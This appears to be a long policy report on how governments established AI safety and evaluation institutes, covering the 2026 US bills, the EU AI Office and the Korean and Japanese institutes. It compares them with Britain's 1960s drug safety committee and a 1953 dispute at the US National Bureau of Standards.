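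The bills would do less to insulate the center from political influence, which was another of Transformer's arguments for codifying it. None would have prevented the 2026 halt on model reports. Under the committee bill, the director "may" publish evaluations, so a director chosen by the secretary could keep them private. A statute would not guarantee funding either. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by ending its funding, while leaving its founding law in place. Both of Obernolte's texts also have expiry dates, after which a secretary could presumably still run the center under NIST's general powers, as now, but would no longer have to.

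Congress also has less power than it once did to protect an agency's head from dismissal. The law creating the Federal Trade Commission allowed the president to remove its members only for causes such as neglect of duty. Trump dismissed one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, anyway. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for him six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld this protection. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who use it must answer to him under threat of removal.

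On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court upheld similar removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of that body's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A new AI center has no such tradition. The Court also did not decide whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", whom a more senior official supervises. The center's director would probably be one, since the Commerce Secretary would appoint and supervise him. Older decisions let Congress limit the removal of some inferior officers, but *Slaughter* has put those decisions in doubt.

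The more power Congress gives an AI center, the less it may be able to protect the center's director from removal. The Court treated making binding rules, judging cases and suing companies as executive power. A center that only tests models with their owners' consent does none of these things, so Congress would have a better argument for protecting its director. The center in the Great American AI Act would license auditors, set fees by regulation and refer companies for enforcement, so it would be much more like the Federal Trade Commission.

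None of the four bills includes limits on dismissal. The staff's jobs may also be less secure after *Slaughter*. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the ruling could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees, but noted that other precedents protect them.

Congress still has ways to protect the center's work. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can require Senate consent for an appointment or set procedures an agency must follow before it acts. For instance, it could require the center to publish its findings within a fixed time after a model's release, with dangerous details removed. A president could replace the director, but the new director would have the same duty to publish.

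### Status in December 2026

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The AI Security and Innovation Act had made the most progress, with a unanimous committee vote in June, but there was no sign of a vote in the full House. The new Young–Cantwell bill, S. 3952, was before the Senate Commerce Committee. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

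The Great American AI Act met opposition almost at once, because it would also block many state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Transformer wrote in July that the restriction on states had left the draft almost no chance of passing in this Congress, and that its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately. The dispute was mostly about state laws, so it is weak evidence about support for the center, which Republicans and Democrats had backed together in committee.

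Senators became more interested in compulsory rules that fall. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were considering a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would also let the government block the release of unsafe models, and companies could challenge a block in court. The senators had not published a text by mid-September. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed compulsory testing under the Department of Energy in 2025, were also pressing for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

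On October 7, Cantwell released a six-point plan that went well beyond the bill she had sponsored in February. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that, under the plan, NIST would set standards for frontier models, including standards on losing control of them. Government and private testers would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. A committee aide suggested that the government should test for weapons risks, while private testers could check whether AI agents deceive their operators. Cantwell had not yet written a bill or decided on penalties.

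Two other members, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, prepared a bill in September to create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

The main dispute in the Thune talks was over who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, which could give the center a compulsory role for the first time. Cruz later told reporters that he wanted a role for "independent judges". If he meant private testers, the center might supervise them, as in Obernolte and Trahan's draft, or have no part in the new system.

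## The European Union, South Korea, Japan and other countries

By the fall of 2024, seven jurisdictions had AI safety institutes or something similar. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups together the British, American and Japanese institutes, which all owed much to the Bletchley summit. All three were part of government but could not regulate companies. They relied on technical specialists and dealt with the safety of advanced AI rather than with AI policy in general. Model evaluations were central to their research, their work on standards and their cooperation with outsiders.

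Araujo and colleagues saw this lack of power mostly as an advantage. An agency that hands out money or penalties needs slow procedures to treat people fairly, whereas a small group of specialists can keep up with the technology and stay out of political fights. They also suggested that companies cooperated partly because refusing might lead governments to impose stricter rules. That only works while companies take the threat seriously, and British ministers have kept postponing their promised bill. Even in 2024, the press reported that companies were not giving the British institute the access it wanted, though the institute denied this.

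Two years later, none of the British, American and Japanese institutes can compel a company to hand over a model, and only the Japanese one still has "safety" in its name. The larger change came in the European Union and South Korea, where officials quickly set up a body under existing powers and lawmakers wrote it into a general AI law within a few months. British ministers and American legislators have proposed writing their institutes into law too, but have not done so.

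### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, founded the AI Office through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, but neither the Parliament nor the member states had formally adopted it yet. The Commission wrote that the decision should take effect "as a matter of urgency, ahead of the adoption" of the act, so that preparations could begin. It took effect on February 21.

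Article 1 of the decision establishes the office and makes it "part of the administrative structure" of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department. Like the British institute, the office is therefore a division of a department and not a separate legal person.

The Commission had considered giving the office slightly more independence. Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement* reported that an earlier draft included a separate budget line, and that officials were still discussing how much autonomy the office should have. The final decision dropped this line. It makes the office subject to the department's annual management plan, staffs it partly with officials redeployed from there, and funds its operations from Digital Europe, an existing spending program. Araujo and colleagues put the initial funding at €46.5 million.

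Some of the tasks in Article 3 resemble those of the first-wave institutes. The office was to work on "developing tools, methodologies and benchmarks for evaluating capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, especially very large ones. But the Commission also asked it to investigate possible violations of the coming law, collect complaints, and help prepare formal decisions against companies. Article 2 added the economic aim of supporting faster development and use of trustworthy AI. The Commission combined testing, enforcement and promotion in one office from the start, whereas Britain had separated testing from promotion.

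In February 2024 the office could only prepare to enforce rules, because a decision about the Commission's own organization cannot impose duties on companies. The AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, created those duties. It gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, according to *European Artificial Intelligence Office*, an entry in Kris Yotam's wiki. The Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office but keeps the powers. The act defines the office as one of the Commission's functions and treats any reference to the office as a reference to the Commission.

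These powers go well beyond those of the British or American testers. Officials can demand documents from a company, evaluate its model, and ask for access to the model's source code if necessary. They can also require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The companies' duties began in August 2025, and the act set August 2, 2026, as the start of enforcement.

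That was about a month before the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from the British testers. A European official in the same position could have cited a legal power, but probably not a right to test every new model before its release. The Commission can evaluate a model if a company's documents leave doubts about whether it has complied, or if officials need to investigate a serious risk at the European level. The law also applies to models offered on the European market, so a company under pressure from Washington could delay its European release.

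Under the AI Act, the Commission would have to supervise AI companies even if it renamed the AI Office or merged it with another unit. Only the Parliament and the member states' governments, acting on a proposal from the Commission, could remove that duty. The Commission could change the office itself more easily, and it noted in January 2024 that it might revise the office's founding decision once the act was in place.

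The act did little to increase the office's autonomy. The office's engineers can recommend a fine, but the politically appointed commissioners decide whether to impose it, and they may be worried about a trade dispute with the United States. The EU has carried out only one of the two reforms that British ministers promised in 2024. It has given the state a power over companies but has not moved the testers further from politicians.

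Araujo and colleagues noted that the EU AI Office was the only one of the seven bodies with an explicit link to regulation, and thought that most other countries should avoid one. Their concern is reasonable, since companies may tell a regulator's engineers only what the law requires. But the office also has an AI safety unit and held technical talks with the American institute in 2024, so it has tried to combine regulation with technical safety work. There will be more evidence of whether companies still talk to it freely once it is clear whether it fines them.

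### South Korea

South Korea's government formalized its plan for an institute at the AI summit it hosted with Britain in Seoul in May 2024, according to Yoo, Noh and colleagues, researchers at a Korean software policy institute. The Ministry of Science and ICT opened the AI Safety Institute on November 27, 2024, in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. The ministry placed it within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state research center, which gave it a legal home, laboratories and an employer for its staff before any law mentioned it.

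The institute was meant to respond to risks from AI's technical limits, misuse and loss of control. But its first director, Kim Myung-joo, also promised to help Korean companies reduce risks "that hinder their global competitiveness", according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. At the opening, 24 companies, universities and research bodies signed an agreement to work with the institute on policy, evaluation and research. The Korean institute therefore had a commercial purpose from its first day, six months before Lutnick added "innovation" to the American center's name.

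The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, also known in English as the AI Framework Act, four weeks later. In its statement on the vote, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) listed the institute and a national AI committee as parts of a new system for promoting AI. The government promulgated the act on January 21, 2025, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. The act gave a legal basis to an institute that was already open, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's research center CSET, instead describes the law as establishing an AI safety research institute.

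Article 12 provides for the institute, whose stated purpose is to secure AI safety by, among other things, "protecting people's lives", in the translation that CoinGeek quoted. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), a report by ITIF, an American think tank skeptical of much technology regulation, lists duties under the article that include analyzing risks, developing standards and technologies for safety evaluations, and cooperating with other countries. As the Assembly passed it, the article lets the minister operate such an institute but does not require him to. This is weaker than the "shall establish" of the American bills, and a minister who lost interest could probably neglect the institute without breaking the law.

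Article 12 still gives the Korean institute's mandate a legal protection that the British institute's lacks. Peter Kyle could drop bias from the British remit with a press release because no law had put it there. A Korean minister could neglect one of the duties in Article 12, but only the Assembly could delete it. The Assembly amended the act shortly before it took effect, and the amended version still includes Article 12, under the heading "AI Safety Institute" (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026).

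Other articles of the act bind companies. Under Article 32, a company with an AI system above a certain size must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout the system's life, and report the results to the ministry. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training, the figure Biden chose in 2023 and ten times the EU's. Article 40 lets the ministry inspect a company's premises, demand data if it suspects a violation, and order the company to correct the problem.

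Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported in January 2026 that Korean officials called the country's safety duties for frontier AI a world first. The claim is doubtful because the EU's rules for the largest models had already applied for five months. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* gives Korea's maximum administrative fine as 30 million won, or about $21,000. The EU's maximum, at €15 million or more, is several hundred times higher. The Korean ministry also planned not to impose fines for at least the first year. Such a fine would hardly affect a large developer, although the developer might still want to avoid an inspection or a public order to correct its product.

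According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, these powers belong to the minister, who both enforces the act and operates the institute. The institute could become the ministry's technical adviser, interpreting the companies' reports and examining their systems during an investigation. That role might interfere with its AI safety consulting service, which the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Policy* lists among the institute's main responsibilities, alongside responding to national security risks. A company that asks for advice about a weakness in its system may wonder whether the ministry will hear of it.

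ITIF argued that the Assembly should drop the threshold because the amount of computing used in training does not reliably predict how risky a system is. It proposed that the Assembly instead authorize the institute to test AI systems already in use in important sectors, track their failures, and publish the findings. This would give the institute a more visible job than Article 12 does. But testing only after release could come too late for the dangers that most concerned the founders of the first institutes, such as help with biological weapons, because a single misuse could do great damage. The law may change anyway, since the ministry has opened an early review of it, according to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*.

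South Korea also changed governments soon after founding its institute. President Yoon Suk Yeol lost office in April 2025 after his attempt to impose martial law, and voters elected Lee Jae-myung of the opposing party that June. The institute kept its name and its work on safety. This is consistent with imprinting, but the new government had no need to change an institute that its own members had voted for. Lee's party already controlled the Assembly when the act passed, and both main parties had supported the bill.

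### Japan

Japan announced its AI Safety Institute in December 2023 and opened it in February 2024, without passing a law. It put the institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which is under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, works on cybersecurity and runs national examinations for computer engineers. The agency has its own statute and, unlike a British directorate, its own legal personality.

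Araujo and colleagues describe the institute in one place as under the government's Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, and in another as part of the promotion agency. Both descriptions are useful, because the agency provides the staff and offices, while the Cabinet Office and a group of ministries, including those for the economy, communications and foreign affairs, jointly steer the work. It would be hard for one minister to redirect the institute the way Kyle and Lutnick redirected theirs. But the ministries may agree only on cautious projects, and each can leave the others to defend the institute's budget.

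The Japanese mandate was also more modest. The institute was to survey AI safety, examine evaluation methods and help create standards, and it explicitly ruled out doing research and development. Araujo and colleagues expected it to use tests that the British and American institutes had developed. One of its first products compared Japan's AI guidelines for business with NIST's framework for managing AI risks, so that a company already following one could see how it relates to the other. The institute also aimed to strengthen the business environment in Japan, so a later government that cared more about growth than about safety would have found little to remove from its mandate.

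In May 2025 Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed a law to promote the development and use of AI. The law has chapters on basic policies, a national AI plan and an AI Strategy Headquarters in the Cabinet, led by the prime minister, but none on the institute (Japanese Law Translation, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律*, 2025). It therefore changed who directs AI policy in Japan but not the institute's legal basis. The cabinet can use the national plan to give the institute more work, which a later cabinet can remove.

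Japan and South Korea passed general AI laws within six months of each other, and both already had institutes by then. The Korean Assembly wrote its institute into a law that also put duties on developers, whereas the Diet wanted a law that would mainly encourage AI, and it included no fines. A legislature that does not intend to regulate companies has less reason to decide who should test their products. This may also help explain why the American bills, most of which leave testing voluntary, have not seemed urgent to Congress.

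### Singapore, Canada, France, India and Australia

The other governments founded their institutes by designation or announcement, and mostly relied on organizations that already existed.

| Country | Founding step | Host | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Designation of an existing center, May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Research and testing methods |
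| Canada | Funding promise, April 2024; launch, November 2024 | Department of Innovation, Science and Economic Development | Research through two established bodies |
| France | Government announcement, January 2025 | A network that the prime minister's defense and security secretariat coordinates | Evaluation and security research |
| India | Ministerial announcement, January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, a program of the electronics and IT ministry | Research and standards suited to Indian conditions |
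| Australia | Ministerial announcement, November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Testing, monitoring and advice to government |

Singapore's center dates from 2022, when the government gave it the equivalent of about $37 million to develop technologies for trust, such as ways for organizations to share data without exposing it. Five months after the center was designated a safety institute, Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether it had become one in more than name. The center has since partly answered that question by helping to lead international tests of how well models' safeguards work in languages other than English, a subject relevant to Singapore because it has four official languages.

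Canada began with funding, which was the more usual approach. The finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, announced C$50 million for an institute in April 2024, and the industry department launched it that November. The department assigned much of the research to other organizations. CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, funds academics through competitions, while the National Research Council, the government's main laboratory, carries out projects that the government chooses. The Canadian AI Safety Institute is known as CAISI. The American center adopted the same initials in June 2025, when it dropped "safety" from its name.

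In 2024 Araujo and colleagues thought France might begin a "second wave" of institutes with more interest in innovation. On January 31, 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, the French government announced a national institute for AI evaluation and security (INESIA). INESIA connects the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a government office that analyzes digital platforms, without creating a new legal body. Each keeps its own staff and legal powers.

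This was a cheap and quick way to combine France's existing expertise. It also means that INESIA has little of its own for a later government to abolish, and little power to stop a member from turning to other work. Its name is weak evidence of a turn away from safety, because the French word *sécurité* can mean either "safety" or "security".

India fits the idea of a second wave better. Electronics and IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on January 30, 2025. The government had decided to emphasize standards, identifying risks and detecting harm over regulation, and the institute's first budget might be 200 million rupees, or a little over $2 million, according to *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, another entry in Kris Yotam's wiki. The institute planned a "hub-and-spoke" design, in which a small central office gives projects to universities and companies.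 Its research was to use Indian data and reflect the country's social and linguistic diversity, according to Cliffipedia's *AI Safety Institute*. India can do this research without early access to anyone's unreleased models, unlike research into whether the newest American model can help to build a weapon.

Australia, the last of the five, announced its institute in November 2025 with A$29.9 million in funding and planned to open it in early 2026 inside the industry department. The institute is to test and monitor advanced AI and tell ministers where existing laws leave gaps, but other regulators will continue to enforce those laws. The government chose the name "AI Safety Institute" even though Britain had abandoned it nine months earlier.

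### The international network

Ten countries and the EU declared at the Seoul summit in May 2024 that they wanted their institutes to work together, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Australia and Kenya had no institute when they joined, and Australia announced one a year later. The EU sent an office that was about to become a regulator. The members signed a joint mission statement but not a treaty, so any of them could leave or stop taking part.

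The members hoped to agree on how to test models, so that a result from one country would mean the same in another. For their first joint exercise, several of them tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and compared their results. Anyone could download the model, so they didn't need to ask a company for access. Unreleased models are harder to share. Araujo and colleagues pointed out that a network could save companies from dealing with each institute separately, but would also give more people in more countries a chance to leak valuable or dangerous information. A company might reasonably trust the British testers with a new model but object to ten governments receiving the results.

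The network soon lost much of the political support for doing its work under the name of safety. Kore and Dhawan wrote in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that France and others appeared to have moved the summits' focus away from safety by the Paris meeting of February 2025. Britain and the United States renamed their institutes within four months of that meeting. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as its coordinator.

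The new name left out "security" and "innovation" as well as "safety", so governments that disagreed about the purpose of testing could all accept it. It also described the members' joint work since San Francisco fairly accurately. Several members, including Japan, South Korea and Canada, still called their own institutes safety institutes, which suggests that the two governments that started the movement in 2023 had more influence over the network's name than over the names of their partners' institutes.

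## Britain's Committee on Safety of Drugs, 1963 to 1971

The closest British precedent for the AI institute is probably the Committee on Safety of Drugs, which reviewed new medicines from the start of 1964 until a statutory system replaced it in 1971. Like the institute, it examined products before their release, had no legal powers and relied on companies' consent. Parliament later wrote most of its work into law.

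Britain set up the committee in response to thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness. The drug went on sale in Britain in 1958, and its distributor withdrew it at the end of 1961, after doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects, especially missing or shortened limbs. At the time, British law controlled a few groups of drugs, such as opiates and antibiotics, but companies could sell most other new drugs on their own responsibility. In his *Spectator* column *Living with Drugs*, Wilson doubted that any control system of the time would have stopped thalidomide, because nobody was then thinking about damage to the fetus.

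Ministers consulted a panel of medical advisers led by Lord Cohen of Birkenhead. In interim advice printed in Hansard (1962), the official record of Parliament, the panel said that manufacturers should remain responsible for laboratory tests on new drugs. In its full report the following spring, it recommended an independent expert committee to judge whether those tests, and later trials on patients, were adequate. The government accepted the recommendation on April 4, according to Hansard (1963), and said that the industry and the medical profession had promised to cooperate.

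Two members of the panel dissented because they thought a voluntary scheme would not be enough. Ministers replied that they were already reviewing the law with a view to legislation, but that action on safety should not wait for a new law. Sixty years later, Sunak gave a similar reason for acting on AI without legislation.

The scheme met stronger criticism in the House of Lords six days later, according to Hansard. Edith Summerskill, a Labour peer and a doctor, called the panel's report a "miserable little mouse" and said the plan was just what the drug industry wanted. Lord Taylor argued that it would penalize companies that tested their drugs properly and favor those that did not bother. Voluntary schemes generally have this weakness, because careful companies accept the cost and delay while careless ones can stay out, and how much it mattered here depended on how many did.

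### Three safety nets

By the middle of May, the health minister, Enoch Powell, had invited Sir Derrick Dunlop, a professor of therapeutics at Edinburgh, to chair the committee. Two trade associations, one for makers of prescription drugs and the other for makers of remedies sold directly to the public, promised that their members would consult the committee and would not start a clinical trial or sell a new drug against its advice. AI companies have promised the British institute less. They agreed to let it test their models but did not agree to hold back a model that worried the testers.

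Mansel-Jones (1971), in *Drug Safety Control in the United Kingdom*, described the review as three safety nets. He was the committee's medical assessor, so he knew the work well but was not a neutral observer. Before a company tried a drug on patients, it sent the committee data on the drug's chemistry, effects on animals and potential to cause birth defects. The reviewers used these data to judge what the drug might do in humans and how wide its margin of safety was.

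Reviewers made a second check before the drug went on sale, comparing the clinical trial records with the company's proposed use. If patients were likely to take a drug for years, as with contraceptive pills or treatments for diabetes, the company also had to supply further animal studies. After the drug went on sale, the committee relied on doctors' reports of suspected side effects and on intensive monitoring in hospitals.

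The committee's members were unpaid, practising doctors. By 1971 they had a full-time staff of nine doctors and three pharmacists, two-thirds of whom dealt with applications for trials and sales. So few people could manage partly because companies did the experiments and the committee read the results. The AI institute runs its own tests, so it needs many more people and the product itself, but its findings depend less on what a company has chosen to measure.

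The committee did much of its business by telephone. Staff who found a problem in an application could call the company's medical director without waiting for the next meeting. The Spectator's *Red taping drugs* (1970) put the average time for deciding whether a drug could go on sale at under three months, faster than in any other country with comparably sophisticated controls. Most of the staff had worked in the industry, which probably made these calls easier but might also have led outsiders to question their impartiality.

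By February 1965 the committee had rejected ten drugs. Kenneth Robinson, the health minister, told MPs that the committee had no evidence that any of them were on sale (Hansard, 1965). The number understates the committee's effect, because a company that could not satisfy the reviewers usually withdrew its application before they refused it. Wilson compared such a company to an outmaneuvered chess player retiring from the game. These withdrawals kept relations with companies friendly but left the public with little idea of which drugs had caused concern.

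### Companies that went ahead anyway

The committee could not punish a company that ignored it. In July 1965 Robinson said that five drugs, each from a different manufacturer, appeared to have gone on sale without clearance. He attributed all five to misunderstandings. The committee had since cleared three, and the other two were no longer on the market. In a written answer to Parliament, Robinson said it would be "invidious" to name the drugs or their makers (Hansard, 1965).

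This was a fairly good result for a scheme with no penalties, since every known case ended in clearance or in the drug leaving the market. But some patients may have taken these drugs before the committee looked at them. By keeping the names secret, Robinson also gave up publicity, one of his few ways of putting pressure on a company, although his discretion may have encouraged other companies to admit their mistakes.

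### Why most companies complied

Wilson and *Red taping drugs* both argued that companies obeyed the committee because they feared legislation. This can't be the whole explanation, since ministers had said in April 1963 that they meant to legislate anyway. But companies could still hope to delay the law and influence its contents. The threat was also credible after 1964, because Robinson had opposed the voluntary scheme when it was first proposed, according to the *Spectator*, and had said a Labour government would never agree to it.

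The state also paid for most of the medicines that British patients used. In an exchange recorded in Hansard in the mid-1960s, the MP Laurence Pavitt put the National Health Service's spending on drugs at £100 million a year. Ministers had limited control over this spending because family doctors chose the drugs. Powell (1966), in *A new look at Medicine and Politics 6*, called the state's commitment to pay for them "open-ended" and estimated that hospitals accounted for only about a tenth of the supply by value.

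The government had also not been eager to use its position as a customer. *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)*, a history of an anti-inflammatory drug, says that officials in the early 1950s avoided controls on drug costs that might complicate relations with a strong exporting industry. A company that defied Dunlop probably had more to fear from doctors, who might stop prescribing its drug if they learned that his committee had not cleared it.

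Companies also had something to gain, because after thalidomide, approval by respected doctors could help them sell a new drug. Even before the panel's final report, Robinson told the Commons that many medical and industry bodies favored an independent committee (Hansard, 1963). The trade associations made the scheme easier to arrange, because ministers could negotiate with them rather than with each company, but they did not represent all of them. In 1971 Pavitt complained that companies outside the main association were missing out on consultations about the new law. The minister replied that consultation was wide and included every organization known to represent drug companies (Hansard, 1971).

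### What the committee missed

*Red taping drugs* was too generous in claiming that the committee had not made "a single important boob" by November 1970. The committee's review before sale covered only new drugs, so thousands of older ones stayed on the market without it. One was Primodos, a hormone tablet that doctors used as a pregnancy test. In 1967 Isabel Gal, a pediatrician, published a small study in *Nature* that suggested a link between such tests and birth defects, but British regulators did not warn doctors until 1975. Researchers still disagree about whether the tablets caused the defects. Because Primodos had been on sale since the late 1950s, only the third safety net, which depended most on busy doctors filling in forms, could have caught it.

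The committee's remit also left a gap in the control of manufacturing, so a drug could pass review and still reach patients as a badly made tablet. Mansel-Jones acknowledged that nobody had independently checked whether small producers met the official standards they claimed to meet.

### The Medicines Act

In its report for 1965, the committee said that, thanks to the manufacturers, its lack of legal powers had not hampered it, but it asked for the arrangements to be given a permanent place in law. Hansard's *Medicines Bill* records that Robinson cited this when he presented his bill to the Commons in 1968, and that he said the bill would have been worse without four years of the committee's experience. Parliament passed the bill that year, and the new system took effect in 1971.

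| | Voluntary scheme | Medicines Act 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Companies promised to seek clearance | Companies needed a certificate for clinical trials and a licence for sale |
| Decision | The committee advised, and companies promised to comply | Ministers decided, after consulting experts before any refusal on safety, quality or efficacy |
| Drugs already on sale | Monitoring of side effects | Automatic "licences of right", with reviews to follow |
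| Manufacturing | Outside the scheme | Licences for manufacturers and a new inspectorate, with five inspectors at first |
| Disputes | Telephone calls and quiet withdrawals | Formal hearings and a limited right to go to the High Court |

The greatest change was in how officials could refuse a drug. Under the voluntary scheme, a telephone call had often been enough. Under the new system, if the expert committee was inclined to advise against a drug, the company could first put its case to the committee. If the committee still advised refusal, the company had 28 days to ask for a review by the Medicines Commission, a new advisory body. Ministers then decided, but if they wanted to depart from the experts' advice, they had to offer the company another hearing. The company then had six weeks to ask the High Court to quash the decision, but only on the ground that ministers had exceeded their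 powers or broken the required procedure.

Robinson hoped that companies would rarely use these procedures. He promised to keep the committee's flexible way of working and to combine its staff with the licensing staff, so that applicants would still deal with people who knew the experts' views. Maurice Macmillan, for the Conservatives, objected that a later minister could ignore the minister's intentions, because Parliament was passing only the words of the bill. He also thought the inspectors' powers to enter premises went too far.

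In practice, much of the old system survived. Dunlop became the first chairman of the Medicines Commission, and a new Committee on Safety of Medicines, with a similar structure, took over his committee's work. The law had given officials power to compel companies, but *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, found that the government kept its cooperative relationship with British manufacturers throughout these changes.

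This continuity is weak evidence of imprinting, because the minister wanted it. Carpenter's theory of reputation fits better, since Robinson had criticized the voluntary scheme but, after four years of its work, was promising Parliament to preserve its methods. The treatment of older drugs is a more likely example of imprinting, because the scheme's founders had concentrated on new drugs after thalidomide and that emphasis lasted long afterward under the Act. According to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*, the government set up a committee to review the older drugs only in 1975, in response to a European directive, and the review lasted until 1990. But the delay also had a practical reason, since a small staff could not have examined thousands of products at once.

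The statute also made small corrections harder. In June 1971 the government had to introduce another bill because of doubts about whether the Act allowed it to charge fees for licences of right (Hansard, 1971).

### The Voluntary Licensing Authority

Britain followed a similar path with human embryo research. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization was born in July 1978, and in 1982 the government appointed an inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. She recommended in 1984 that a statutory authority should license both the research and fertility treatment. Many MPs wanted to go further, and in February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research. Enoch Powell, the minister who had appointed Dunlop, introduced the bill, but it later ran out of time.

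The next month, the Medical Research Council, a public body that funds research, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority. AIM25, a guide to London archives, describes the authority as an interim measure. Researchers, who might otherwise have faced a ban, had a stronger reason to cooperate than the drug companies had.

Ministers kept a greater distance from this authority than from Dunlop's committee. The authority cost £82,000 in its first financial year (Hansard (1986)), and the college had agreed to pay a share. When an MP asked about the authority's first annual report, the health department replied only that it had "noted with interest" what the authority had sent (Hansard (1986)). In 1989 the authority replaced "Voluntary" in its name with "Interim", apparently to remind the government that the authority was still waiting for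 a law.

Parliament passed the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* that November, and the new Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority took over in August 1991. The authority licenses clinics and research projects, as its voluntary predecessor did, but participation is now compulsory. According to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*, penalties for breaking the rules include up to ten years in prison.

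### How far the comparison with AI goes

In both cases, the act that replaced the voluntary body passed a little over five years after the body was founded. The British AI institute turned three in November 2026, so its lack of a statute is not yet unusual. Experience with the earlier bodies also suggests that a period of voluntary work can improve the eventual law, as Robinson said of his bill, and that regulators and companies can stay on friendly terms after the statutory system begins.

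However, the earlier bodies had more influence over the people they supervised. A drug company that wanted British sales needed British doctors to prescribe its products, and an embryo researcher in Britain needed a British laboratory and often public money. The leading AI developers are American and can sell their models almost everywhere. Also, no foreign government asked companies to withhold products from Dunlop's reviewers, as the White House reportedly did with AI models in September 2026.

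AI also changes faster than medicines did. A three-month review was quick for a drug that would stay chemically the same for decades, but an AI developer may replace its best model within three months. Dunlop's reviewers could also draw on established methods of testing for toxicity in animals, whereas AI testers are still working out how to measure some of the dangers they look for.

The third safety net would be especially hard to copy for AI. Patients got new drugs through doctors, who usually wanted to know if a treatment had done harm. Most people use AI models without a professional in that role, and someone who uses one to plan a cyberattack has good reason to hide it.

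## The National Bureau of Standards and the battery additive dispute of 1953

Dunlop's committee had no statutory basis, yet ministers supported its work until the end. The US National Bureau of Standards had been a statutory body for half a century by 1953, when the Secretary of Commerce forced out its director over tests of a battery additive. The Bureau later became NIST, which houses the American AI center.

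Congress created the Bureau in 1901 to keep the national standards of measurement and to develop new ones for industry, according to NIST's *The National Bureau of Standards at Mid-Century*. The Bureau could test products but had no power to regulate them. Two agencies with such powers acted on its results. The Post Office could cut off a fraudulent business's mail, and the Federal Trade Commission could take action against false advertising. Testing for regulators cost $25,000 in 1952, a twentieth of 1 percent of the Bureau's budget, according to NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of the agency's official history.

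The Bureau also had rules to keep it from judging brands. It normally tested a commercial product only when another government agency asked, and it published findings about classes of products without naming individual products unless the manufacturers agreed.

### Salts for tired batteries

When a lead-acid car battery runs down, fine crystals of lead sulfate form on its plates. If it then sits unused for a long time, the crystals grow, and the battery gives little current and becomes hard to charge. Alternating slow charging with discharging can often revive it. Companies had sold additives for the problem since about 1915. The Bureau began testing them in 1919, never found one that helped, and condemned them as a class in a 1931 circular.

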